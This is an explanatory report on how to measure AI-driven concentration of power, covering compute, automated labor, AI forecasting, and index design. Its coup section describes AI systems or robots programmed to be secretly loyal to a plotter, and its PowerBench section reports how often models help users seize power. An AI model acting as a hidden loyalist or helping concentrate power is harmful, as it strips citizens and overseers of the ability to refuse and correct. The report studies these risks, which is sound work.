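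Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* supplies most of the inputs for GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in the autumn of 2025. OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models, enough for around 10^25 operations a day. Each token, the word or piece of a word that a model processes, took 100 to 600 billion operations. A software task that would take a person an hour took GPT-5 between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. With 250 billion operations per token and 300,000 tokens per task, a task takes 7.5 × 10^16 operations. The rest follows:

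- OpenAI could attempt 10^25 / (7.5 × 10^16) = 133 million one-hour tasks a day.
- If half the results are acceptable, that leaves 67 million.
- A person who works eight hours completes eight, so OpenAI has 8.3 million worker-equivalents.

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they are.

| Input | Range | Worker-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Operations available per day | 4 × 10^24 to 2.5 × 10^25 | 3.3 to 21 million |
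| Operations per token | 600 billion to 100 billion | 3.5 to 21 million |
| Tokens per task | 1 million to 100,000 | 2.5 to 25 million |
| Share of tasks done acceptably | 2.5% to 100% | 0.4 to 17 million |
| Tasks a person does per day | 16 to 4 | 4.2 to 17 million |
| All five together | | 10,000 to 625 million |

The first range reflects Epoch's assumption that chips running models achieve only 5 to 30 percent of their rated speed. The last reflects the assumption that a programmer who knows the code well might finish sixteen of these tasks in a day, while one who spends half the day in meetings might finish only four. It is unlikely that all five errors are in the same direction, but even Epoch's estimate of 7 million digital workers has a 90 percent range of 400,000 to around 300 million.

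Much of that range comes from how tokens are converted into people. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours uses about 240,000 tokens, so GPT-5's output would equal that of 80 million workers. Counting the tokens GPT-5 needs for a task that takes a person an hour gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. A third method, dividing OpenAI's compute by the estimated computing power of a human brain, gives around 100,000. The task-based method is the best of the three because it compares finished work, whereas nobody knows how many of a model's tokens equal one human thought. Milkweed, in *Compute as People*, also started from tasks and estimated that half an hour on an H100 replaces an hour of expert labor, for work that models can already do. At that rate, OpenAI's 480,000 H100-equivalents would supply 2.9 million workers.

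Estimates for the near future are larger. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many chips the memory shipped from 2025 through 2027 could support and how many AI agents each chip could run. Because agents work nights and weekends, each one works about as many hours as four employees. With the best current models, the agents would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time workers, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. With a cheaper Chinese model, they would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time workers. These figures include only hours, which amounts to setting q at 100 percent.

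Speed complicates the count further. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company would be able to run about a million AI copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6 percent of its compute. This equals 50 million people in hours of thought. But a copy that fast could finish in a week a chain of reasoning that takes a person a year, which 50 people working in parallel could not do. For large numbers of slower agents, the count may instead overstate what they can accomplish. Phil Trammell argues in a report summarized in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* that progress may depend on how well people or machines can divide work among millions of virtual researchers and recombine the results.

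### How much of the work is acceptable

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives people and models the same tasks and measures each task's difficulty by how long people take. A model's time horizon is the task length, in skilled human time, at which its success rate (q in the formula) is 50 percent.

According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, or 3.3-fold growth a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) puts the current doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

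Individual horizons are much less certain than the trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The earlier task set included few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long those would take a person instead of timing someone. The November update added longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

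The models did worse on the open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A single value of q therefore cannot describe a job that mixes coding with deciding what to build. If a model does the coding half instantly and a person must still do the other half, that person's output can at most double, however many agents are available.

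The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI completes paid freelance work to an acceptable standard. It consists of 240 projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the projects came from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* reports that they took professionals more than 6,000 hours, so the average project took more than 25 hours and was worth about $600. Human evaluators compare each AI result with a paid professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good, a standard that Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* equates with what a paying client would accept.

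*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the measure, and the best agent at the time scored 2.5 percent, or six of 240 projects. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 later scored 16.1 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3 percent, or about 99 projects. The margin of error with 240 projects is roughly six percentage points, far smaller than the rise.

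The rate counts all projects equally, whatever they are worth. If the AI succeeds mainly on shorter projects, it has automated less than 41 percent of the hours. But a failed project counts as zero even if a freelancer would need only an afternoon to finish it.

Software results can overstate what a model does in other kinds of work. Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour time horizon on METR's tasks but completed about 4 percent of the freelance projects. An analyst who took q from coding tests in early 2026 would have greatly overestimated the supply of automated labor in architecture and animation.

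### How many tasks the chips can attempt

The other part of the formula, C / c, has also grown quickly. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates that capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold annually, based on chip sales and an index of how fast each type of chip runs models. The estimate includes chips that were not yet running.

Multiplying this growth by the rise in the Remote Labor Index gives 4.6 × (41.3 / 2.5) = 76, so the world's worker-equivalents on these freelance projects would have grown 76-fold in about a year. That is probably too high, because Fable 5.2 achieved its score at a high effort setting, which uses more compute per task, and the two growth figures cover somewhat different periods. Even so, this component could change much more than the number of chips over the same period.

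Compute per task also depends on how much text a model has to process at once. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that the world's newest Nvidia chips together could have produced between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second at the end of 2025. This fortyfold range comes mostly from the length of requests, which varies from 8,000 to 128,000 input tokens. Agents that work through large codebases are at the slow end.

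Direct measurement could reduce this uncertainty. Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks AI models and hardware, replays the work of real coding agents on a computing system to find how many agents the system can support at once per megawatt. Multiplying that number by a data center's power supply would give an estimate of C / c for coding without assumptions about tokens. The estimate would soon need updating, because the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to a report by Emberson and Roodman.

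### Activity is not output

Worker-equivalents measure potential labor. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch converts to about 1 million output tokens per employee per working day. That is equivalent to four digital assistants per employee under the thinking-speed conversion, but less than half of one under the task-based conversion, which counts 300,000 tokens as an hour's work. Neither figure measures how much more Meta produced.

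In a field study of programmers, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match (described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*). If activity rises 180 percent and releases 30 percent, each release takes more than twice as much activity as before. An index based on activity would then add 1.8 workers for the average programmer, while one based on releases would add 0.3.

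*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) reports a seemingly more favorable result. It followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is good evidence that the extra changes were not simply defective. But a pull request is an intermediate product, like the coding activity in the other study, and developers under orders to double their output can split one change into two. Counting reversals also misses changes that work but that nobody needed. The two studies are compatible if AI has made code faster to write while reviewing it, deciding what to release and finding users remain slow.

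OpenAI figures discussed by Tunguz, an investor, support the same conclusion. They show that a 40-fold increase in spending on compute went with a threefold increase in hours of work. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention. The formula would count those tasks as acceptable, but a better version would subtract the hours people spent checking and repairing the work.

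Automated AI research is the labor that matters most in a race between developers, and the hardest for outsiders to observe. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually close access to the company. METR could publish its main conclusions, including that AI might be doubling the pace of Anthropic's AI progress, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Measuring the contribution of automated researchers is therefore difficult even with full access.

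### Who gains from automated labor

A digital worker earns no wages, so the value of its work goes to other people. Suppose a company that paid a programmer $75 for an hour-long task now pays a model developer $5. Both prices are within Epoch's estimates of $50 to $100 for a person and $1 to $10 for GPT-5. If half of the $5 pays for computing, the chip owner receives $2.50 and the developer keeps $2.50 for research, staff and profit. The company saves $70, and the programmer loses $75 of income unless other work replaces it.

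Competition determines how long this division lasts. A developer with the only capable model could charge $70 and take most of the gain. If several developers had good models but chips were scarce, chip owners could raise their rents instead. Epoch AI reported that the hourly price of AI chips rose about 30 percent in the first months of 2026. The customer's rivals may also adopt AI and force it to cut prices, which passes the savings on to consumers. The 13-fold annual fall in the cost of a given level of performance suggests that users of older capabilities have kept much of the gain, but buyers of the newest capabilities have fewer alternatives.

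A government gains from automated labor only what it can tax. Suppose a state taxes wages at 30 percent and profits at 20 percent. Before automation, it collected $22.50 from the programmer's hourly wage of $75. After automation, it could collect at most $15, even if the customer, developer and chip owner all paid tax there and had no other costs. If the developer and chip owner were abroad and the customer passed its savings on to consumers, the state would collect almost nothing from the transaction. The United States, which hosts most of the world's AI compute, is better placed to tax automated labor than a country that imports it.

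Income and control can also go to different people. Customers direct most of the agents they rent, so OpenAI does not command its 7 million digital workers from day to day. But the company could reassign some of them. One percent would be 70,000, compared with the combined staff of around 10,000 that Epoch estimates for the frontier laboratories. Access could also become unequal among customers. OpenAI's *The Participation Economy* warns that if only the largest institutions can afford the most capable agents, AI could compound their existing advantages.

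Models differ in quality, so the distribution of worker-equivalents need not match the distribution of compute. By Epoch AI's median estimates, Anthropic used about 68 percent as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025. In Anthropic's results for November 2026, its Fable 5.2 model scored about twice as high on the Remote Labor Index as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If those compute figures still held and both models used the same compute per project, Anthropic would have about a third more worker-equivalents than OpenAI for this kind of work. The calculation combines figures from different dates, but it illustrates how counting worker-equivalents can reverse a ranking based on compute.

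### Income shares, revenue and usage

Labor's share of income is the fraction of national income that people earn by working. It is the most direct economic evidence of a shift from workers to owners, and governments publish it for many countries over long periods. If employers needed people less, as in the human redundancy that Stead and Hobbs describe, the share would eventually fall.

A falling labor share does not by itself mean that workers are poorer. Ferreira (2026), in *Anthropic says AI can boost U.S. GDP by 32%*, describes scenarios in which American GDP reaches $44.4 trillion in four years while some workers lose their jobs. These scenarios come from an economic model and are not evidence that this will happen. If labor starts with 60 percent of income and GDP grows by 32 percent, labor's share could fall to about 45 percent before total wages declined. At that point, workers as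 a group would earn as much as before, while the owners of capital would earn 80 percent more and could outspend them by a wider margin on property, media or politics.

The labor share also does not distinguish profits that go to millions of pension savers from profits that go to a few founders, and it changes with trade, market power and the business cycle. National accounts can also miss AI profits. Juniewicz and colleagues at Epoch estimate that American statistics have understated GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they leave out most of the income that Nvidia generates in the United States. If missing profits came to 2 percent of measured GDP, a published labor share of 60 percent would really be 58.8 percent. When a country imports AI, part of the income its workers lose appears as profit in another country's accounts.

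AI companies' revenue is a more timely measure than an income share, and it can be attributed to a named actor. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, a change that would take years to show up in an income share. But revenue is price times quantity, and the price of a given capability is falling fast. Epoch estimates that the number of tokens processed worldwide grows about tenfold a year. If the price fell 13-fold over the same year and every customer stayed at the same level of performance, revenue would drop by 23 percent even though people were using ten times as much AI. Revenue has risen because customers keep moving to better models. Revenue also leaves out the agents a developer runs for its own research, since no customer pays for them.

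Usage data come closest to showing whether AI is replacing human work. In a survey of 1,106 employed American adults by Epoch and the polling company Ipsos, one in five said AI now does work they once handed to a coworker or contractor. Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026) covers an OpenAI study of workers in the most exposed jobs, such as bookkeepers. These workers used AI three times as much as people in less exposed jobs, measured by the tasks in their jobs that suit AI, but still far less than the technology could in theory handle. A calculation based on what AI could handle would therefore overstate how much labor it has replaced so far.

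Comparing countries by usage is harder. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes a data set built from information about 8.3 million messages, but it covers only ChatGPT. A company that runs an open model on its own chips does not have to report its usage to anyone. Counting messages also gives a student's question the same weight as an instruction that starts a day of automated engineering. It would be more informative to count the hours of agent work completed in each country, weighted by what it would cost to have people do the same work, but each developer can count only its own share of those hours.

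A country that uses a lot of automated labor can also depend on foreign suppliers for it. If its companies rent most of this labor from abroad, they may benefit greatly, but foreign developers set the price and can withdraw the service. A national usage figure would be the same if those companies ran their own models on domestic chips.

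## Decision-making capacity and dependence on human cooperation

A large workforce, human or automated, adds to an actor's power only if someone gives it sensible instructions and it follows them. Decision-making capacity is an actor's ability to gather information, judge it, choose, and have the choice carried out. Researchers have measured this capacity much less well than compute or automated labor. They have tested AI systems' judgment, but most of their work on the other parts is argument rather than measurement.

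### Information, judgment, speed and execution

| Part | What an analyst could measure | Data that exist |
|---|---|---|
| Information | How much of the relevant activity an actor can observe | Census records and age errors, for states only |
| Judgment | How often predictions and choices turn out right | Forecasting contests between AI systems and skilled people |
| Speed | Time from an event to an order | Public dates for laws and court rulings, but little on companies or armies |
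| Execution | Share of orders that people or machines carry out | State-capacity estimates, which are indirect, and few records of refused orders |

AI may give an actor more information without any new data collection. Suppose a police force has 10,000 cameras and 50 officers who can each watch ten screens, so they see 5 percent of the footage. Software that watches every camera increases what the force sees twentyfold, although a count of cameras would stay the same.

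If an agency needs four days to gather facts, two to analyze them, three to get approvals and one to act, it responds in ten days. Software that makes the first two steps instant cuts this to four days, and dropping the approvals as well cuts it to one. Once software has sped up the first two steps, most of the remaining delay comes from people who could refuse approval, so an agency that wants to be faster has a reason to remove them from the process.

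*AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) proposes combining the rate, impact and reach of an actor's decisions into one quantity called decision-energy. The paper defends the idea by comparing it to market power, which also has no physical unit. But economists can estimate market power from prices and costs, while decision-energy has not yet been measured. A single score would also hide which component had changed. Faster execution, for example, would only lead an actor with bad information to make mistakes sooner.

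### Testing AI judgment against skilled people

The best-known test of general forecasting is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Epoch AI explains that participants estimate the probabilities of events that have not happened yet, so models cannot have memorized the answers. Some questions come from prediction markets and others from databases on subjects such as armed conflict and the economy. The human comparison group includes superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

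Forecasting contests usually score forecasters by the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, so lower scores are better. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it an 80 percent chance scores 0.04, and one who gave it a 50 percent chance scores 0.25.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI entries were about as accurate as superforecasters, but probably not more accurate. For an entry from Cassi AI, the test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41, so chance could easily explain the gap.

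Good Judgment, a forecasting firm with a commercial interest in human forecasters, disputes the finding. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compared new models with human forecasts from 2024, using statistical adjustments that become less reliable over time. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that only a fraction of the questions have been resolved, and that most of these are short-term or drawn from databases. Both objections are reasonable, and the new round of human forecasts that the institute planned for fall 2026 would answer the first.

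Parity also means less on the market questions than it seems, because ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked whether any forecaster had improved on that price. Of the forecasters with enough resolved questions, 442 did worse and none did reliably better. Cassi's entry and the superforecasters' median came closest. On these questions, the best AI forecaster would have given an actor little information that was not already on a public website.

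In a separate series of contests, professional forecasters beat AI bots in all four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, although one of the differences could have been due to chance. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, professionals still led individual bots on a more recent leaderboard. AI forecasters have therefore roughly caught up with skilled people on one benchmark but not on every test.

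### Why good forecasts may not make good strategy

Rivals, voters and investors react to forecasts, unlike the weather. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, cites the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a bank that fails because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. A strategist has to predict how others will respond to a decision and to what they think the strategist will do next.

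A forecaster also answers questions that someone else has chosen, whereas a government has to notice which questions matter and needs to know what would happen under each option. It then sees the result of only the option it chose, so nobody can score most strategic advice the way they score a forecast. Dahl had the same difficulty with p2, the chance that someone would have acted the same way without being influenced.

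Strategic decisions are also rare. If AI raised the chance of a correct choice from 60 to 65 percent, a bank making 1,000 loan decisions would get 50 more right on average. A president facing three decisions about war would average 0.15 more right, which nobody could distinguish from luck. Better judgment should therefore show up first in frequent, routine decisions, such as those in lending, pricing and policing.

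### How coups depend on cooperation

Even a ruler with excellent information and judgment needs people to carry out orders, and those people can refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in their report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this limit. Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, explained the reasoning in an interview on episode 46 of the podcast *AXRP* (2025).

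Davidson starts from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which treats a military coup as a coordination problem. Soldiers don't want to fight one another, so each tries to end up on the winning side. Plotters capture radio stations and important buildings, announce that the generals support them, and count on nobody contradicting them. A tenth of an army can succeed this way even if most of the other soldiers prefer the old government, because those soldiers don't know they are the majority.

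Plotters who seize power then have to govern. Davidson cites a case in Ghana where military rulers handed power back to a more democratic government because so much of society was dissatisfied. He argues that sufficiently capable AI could do the work of the people whose cooperation such a regime needs.

The same applies to elected leaders who dismantle the checks on their own power step by step, as happened in Venezuela. They usually need a justification that their supporters can accept, whereas AI systems might carry out their policies with less resistance. American soldiers are strongly opposed to breaking the law, but Davidson thinks current law might allow the government to program military robots to obey the president. A plotter could succeed with only 10 percent of the robots secretly loyal to them if the other 90 percent were programmed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

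The historical part of this argument is well supported, but the part about AI is a forecast, since no government has replaced its army with machines. One objection, from a comment on *AI-enabled coups*, is that plotters would have to trust the AI to hand power over to them and could not easily use people to control it. This might deter a careful plotter, but an overconfident one could go ahead anyway and lose control of the AI, which would leave everyone else no better off.

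Singh's account also suggests that human refusal has been a weaker check than it appears. If a tenth of an army can win a coup by bluffing, many soldiers who could refuse do not. Machines built to follow only lawful orders would not act on a false radio announcement, so automation could make coups harder. The effect depends on who writes the machines' instructions and who can change them later.

A small group might also use AI to disable an opponent's systems. In 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, only to selected organizations. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a forum post, argues that such models shrink the "minimum viable coalition", the smallest group that could cause targeted political disruption. It does not estimate the size of that group, which would be very useful to know. The post also points out that Anthropic alone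 decided which organizations, among them Apple, Google and JP Morgan Chase, could use the model to prepare their defenses. It predicts that other developers will gain similar abilities, which would end Anthropic's control over access but give more groups the means to attack.

### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence even if nobody set out to take it. Governments respond to citizens partly because citizens vote, but also because governments need their taxes, military service and willing compliance. Companies likewise need workers, who can strike or avoid an industry they consider harmful.

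AI could make a government less dependent on its citizens. Taxes on AI profits could replace taxes on wages. Automated surveillance and weapons could replace police officers and soldiers, who can refuse orders or let an unpopular government fall. AI could also draft and interpret laws until few people understood them. Governments and companies that kept people in these roles would risk falling behind rivals that did not. Even if elections continued, officials would have less reason to care about voters' needs.

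The best evidence for this argument is that states that live on oil revenue tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues contrast them with South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education and the rule of law, which helped both become democracies two generations later. Norway is one exception to the pattern. It earns a great deal from oil but has remained a democracy, probably because its institutions were already strong when it found oil. But oil states still need human police and officials, so a government that needed neither might be even less responsive than they are.

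In *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Davidson accepts that most people could lose influence this way but doubts that everyone would. If AI does what its human owners want, its profits will go to them. The heads of governments and AI companies could also ask it for honest advice, learn that they were losing control and change course. Davidson guesses that a future in which everyone loses power to well-behaved AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power among people or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He adds that a gradual process would leave more time to respond.

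A defender of the paper answered in *Also very rough response* that leaders may keep formal power but lose real power. The British tax authority collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has little say over it. Government AI might similarly serve the institution while the institution's nominal leaders approve whatever the AI proposes. Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. The history supports this objection, but it does not show that today's leaders would notice a slower loss in time to stop it.

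The two accounts disagree about whether a few identifiable people would still be in control at the end. In both, however, most people lose the ability to withhold something a government or company needs, so the same indicators of concentration would detect the change.

Jedlička's broader criticism is that the scenario includes feedback that speeds up the loss of influence but leaves out the opposition that could slow or reverse it. This is a good reason not to treat the outcome as inevitable. But a strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and automation would remove that need. Resistance is therefore likely to be most effective before AI has taken over much of the work.

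### Three indicators of dependence on people

These arguments suggest three things that analysts could try to observe in governments and companies:

1. The number of people whose refusal could stop an action. Analysts could work this out from staffing records and written procedures, noting whether each person could stop the action alone or only together with others.
2. The share of military, police and administrative tasks that run without human approval. System logs would show this, and purchasing contracts would give a rough indication.
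3. The people who can change a deployed system's instructions. A list of who has access is not enough, because a change may also need a second signature or a court's permission.

Nobody publishes these figures in a form that can be compared between countries, and armed forces have good reasons to keep them secret. Formal approval can also mean very little. An official who approves 1,000 recommendations in an eight-hour day spends about 29 seconds on each. An auditor could test whether such approval is real by inserting some clearly wrong recommendations and counting how many the official rejects.

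### A hypothetical agency before and after automation

A hypothetical agency freezes bank accounts to stop money laundering. It has 100 investigators, 20 lawyers and 10 supervisors, and one person from each group must agree to each freeze. The agency then buys software that selects accounts and instructs the banks by itself. A lawyer checks only accounts of more than $1 million, which are 5 percent of the total. Two engineers maintain the software.

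The head of the agency now orders it to freeze the accounts of 1,000 critics of the government, each with less than $1 million. Suppose each person involved has a 20 percent chance of refusing, independently of the others.

| | Before automation | After, if either engineer can change the instructions | After, if both engineers and a judge must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezes without human approval | 0% | 95% | 95% |
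| People the head may need | 130 | 1 or 2 | 3 |
| Who could stop a given freeze | Any of 3 people | Only both engineers together | Any of 3 people |
| Chance that a given critic's account is frozen | 51% | 96% | 51% |
| Chance that all 1,000 are frozen | Almost zero | 96% | 51% |

Before automation, each freeze requires three people to agree, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51. About half the critics lose access to their money, but with 130 people involved, some will almost certainly refuse, and any of them could warn a court or a journalist. If either engineer can make the change alone, the head fails only if both refuse, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

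Requiring both engineers and a judge to agree brings the risk to each critic back to 51 percent, but now either all 1,000 critics are affected or none are. The share of freezes without human approval is 95 percent under both sets of rules, so that indicator alone would not show the difference between them.

The 20 percent figure is invented, and real figures would be hard to obtain because few organizations record the orders their staff refused. Refusals are also not independent. If Singh is right, people watch what their colleagues do, so the 130 might nearly all comply or nearly all refuse. The table also leaves out the banks, whose employees could question the instructions unless the banks had also automated their side.

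### Whether AI models refuse to help

Some AI models also refuse requests. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) tested how often 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones, refuse requests from users who want to shift power. They wrote 576 such requests of three types, set in contexts ranging from workplaces to governments, and 192 sensitive requests that would not shift power.

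| Type of request | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| The user gains power and nobody loses it | 3.1% |
| Someone else loses power and the user gains none | 14.5% |
| The user takes power from someone else | 23.6% |
| Sensitive request that shifts no power | 20.3% |

Refusal rates for the three types of power-shifting request rose in the same order for all 24 models. The models refused 13.8 percent of requests to take power from an individual and 41.3 percent of requests to take power from a whole society. Refusal rates for other sensitive requests did not rise in this way. This suggests that the models respond to how much power is at stake, not just to whether a request sounds improper.

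The models were also more reluctant to help users who said they were AI agents. They were somewhat more willing to help others take power from the United States than to help American users take it from others, and this bias did not depend on the developer's country. But when the researchers swapped users and targets between the American and Chinese sides, refusal rates changed by no more than 1.7 percentage points.

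Differences between models were much larger, with average refusal rates for the power-shifting requests ranging from 1 to 35 percent. A user refused by one model can try another, so the most permissive capable model matters more than the average. Users can also ask again, but Martorell and colleagues recorded only the first answer. They switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which in a preliminary check of eight models lowered refusals on average. An automated judge graded the answers and agreed with the majority of human graders on 88 percent of a sample of 60.

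PowerBench measures whether a model offers help, not whether the help would work or has shifted any power. None of its requests were for illegal or harmful methods, so the results don't show how the models would respond to someone openly planning a coup. It also tests how models respond to ordinary users, who can't retrain them. A government or company that can retrain a model could remove its refusals before giving it any orders.

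## Combining the components into an index or a dashboard

Compute, automated labor and decision-making capacity are measured in different units, and the data on them range from fairly good to nonexistent. An analyst can merge them into a composite index, which gives each actor one score, or show them side by side on a dashboard. Several groups have already tried one or the other for AI, but most of their results either don't measure power or are unfinished.

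### Existing attempts

Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool gives each country a yearly score based on eight groups of indicators, covering areas such as research, infrastructure, education and public attitudes to AI. These are reasonable signs of a lively AI sector, but some have little to do with power. For example, a country's score could rise because its public came to like AI more, even if the country had gained no influence over anyone.

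Some other national indices leave out important countries. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on AI sovereignty, applies published indicators to France, the United States and China. The OECD.AI Index has five component scores for each of 38 countries, but China is not among them. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index has 2023 scores for all three countries.

In September 2025, five researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, the Australian National University and the research institute Data & Society proposed an AI Power Disparity Index, which is much closer to a measure of power. It would describe relationships between actors in Dahl's terms. For each pair of actors, A and B, it would record A's bases of power, the means by which A can use them, the scope of B's behavior that A can affect, and the degree to which A can change the probability of each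 of B's responses. It would also record what A gives up to make the attempt and what B gives up by complying. For example, if a technology company funds a university's AI research, money is the base, the grants are the means, the choice of research topics is the scope, and the degree is how much the grants change the probability that researchers pick one topic over another.

The proposal begins with four groups: academia, civil society, the technology sector and governments. This gives 12 one-way relationships with six entries each, or 72 entries. The designers say the final version could split the technology sector into ten actors. That would give 156 relationships and 936 entries, many of them about private dealings.

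The framework does not yet have indicators or scores. Its designers recommend choosing the indicators by the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and answer again, repeating the process until the answers stop changing. Anonymity matters because the experts would come from the groups under study and have power over one another. For example, an academic whose laboratory depends on a company's grants might otherwise hesitate to contradict that company's representative.

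The Delphi method can show that experts agree, but they may agree because they share the same mistaken impression. The four groups are also too coarse for a study of concentration. If one company absorbed all its rivals, the technology sector's power over universities might look the same as before, and so might the government's power over companies if one official took control of the government. Splitting the groups solves this problem but requires hundreds more judgments.

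*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) presents a causal loop diagram, which maps how changes in one quantity raise or lower others. The diagram combines cabinets of AI servers into data centers, and data centers into a national total. It also includes limits, such as electricity, water and skilled workers, that a rival state can try to tighten. The diagram has no equations, and its curves of future growth are hypotheses. Clancy and Naugle plan to turn it into a simulation.

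They also propose measures of national AI power, which they call notional. One is a country's total computing capacity. The others count its frontier models in the newest generation, the last three generations and all generations, much as an air force might count its newest jets separately from its whole fleet. They would measure AI sovereignty by the shares of a country's computing capacity and of its models that come from domestic sources.

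The sovereignty measure could be misleading on its own. Suppose a country uses 10 units of computing capacity, 4 of its own and 6 rented from abroad. Its sovereignty is 40 percent. If the foreign supplier cuts it off, its sovereignty rises to 100 percent while its capacity falls from 10 units to 4.

### Normalization and weights

A 2008 handbook from the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre sets out ten steps for building a composite index. The first is to develop a theory of what the index should measure, which the Power Disparity Index already has. The builder then selects data, fills in missing values and examines how the indicators relate to one another, before making the choices that most affect the scores.

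One of those choices is normalization, which puts indicators with different units on a common scale. Suppose three countries have 72, 10 and 2 units of compute. On a scale from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, the middle country's score depends on the method:

| Method | Middle country's score |
|---|---|
| Distance between the lowest and highest amounts | 0.11 |
| The same, using logarithms | 0.45 |
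| Rank | 0.50 |

The first method makes sense if what matters is how much work the chips can do, since 72 units can do 7.2 times as much as 10. Logarithms fit better if each doubling of compute adds about the same advantage. Ranks are hard to defend for compute because they treat a narrow lead and an enormous one alike.

The builder of an index also has to choose weights. CINC gives its six components equal weight. Hanson and Sigman used a statistical model to infer weights from how closely the indicators moved together, while Carroll and Kenkel estimated theirs from the results of disputes. Only the last method checks the weights against something outside the index, and the record on AI is too short for that method.

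The statistical method would give heavy weights to chips, data-center electricity and AI companies' revenue, because all three rise during the same expansion and the model would treat them as measures of one underlying quantity. A measure of how easily officials can refuse an order would get little weight, because it would not move with the other three. The resulting score would track the expansion of AI, whether or not power inside governments was becoming more concentrated.

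### Adding or multiplying

Suppose an actor scores 0.9 on one component and 0.1 on another. Two common rules give very different totals:

- The arithmetic mean is (0.9 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.5.
- The geometric mean is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3.

For an actor that scores 0.9 on one component and 0.1 on the other, a gain of 0.1 on either raises the arithmetic mean from 0.5 to 0.55. The same gain raises the geometric mean from 0.30 to 0.32 if it is on the strong component, and to 0.42 if it is on the weak one. Under the arithmetic mean, a strong component can therefore make up for a weak one point for point, whereas under the geometric mean, a gain on either component is worth less the higher the actor already scores on it relative to the other.

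Some components can't replace each other at all. If a company has 90 percent of the chips it needs for a project but only 10 percent of the electricity, it can run about 10 percent of the project. For components like these, the index should use the lower of the two scores, which is 0.1 in this example.

Choosing between adding and multiplying is harder for people and compute, because the better rule changes as AI systems improve. A government that needs human officials to run its AI systems can't replace one with the other, so multiplying is better. As the systems come to need fewer people, the two become substitutes, and adding becomes more appropriate. An index that used the same rule throughout would miss part of this shift, which it was meant to detect.

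### Testing whether the result is fragile

After combining the components, the builder should recalculate the scores under other defensible choices and report which conclusions still hold. The handbook calls this uncertainty and sensitivity analysis. It also recommends returning to the underlying data to see what drives the results, and comparing the index with other indicators.

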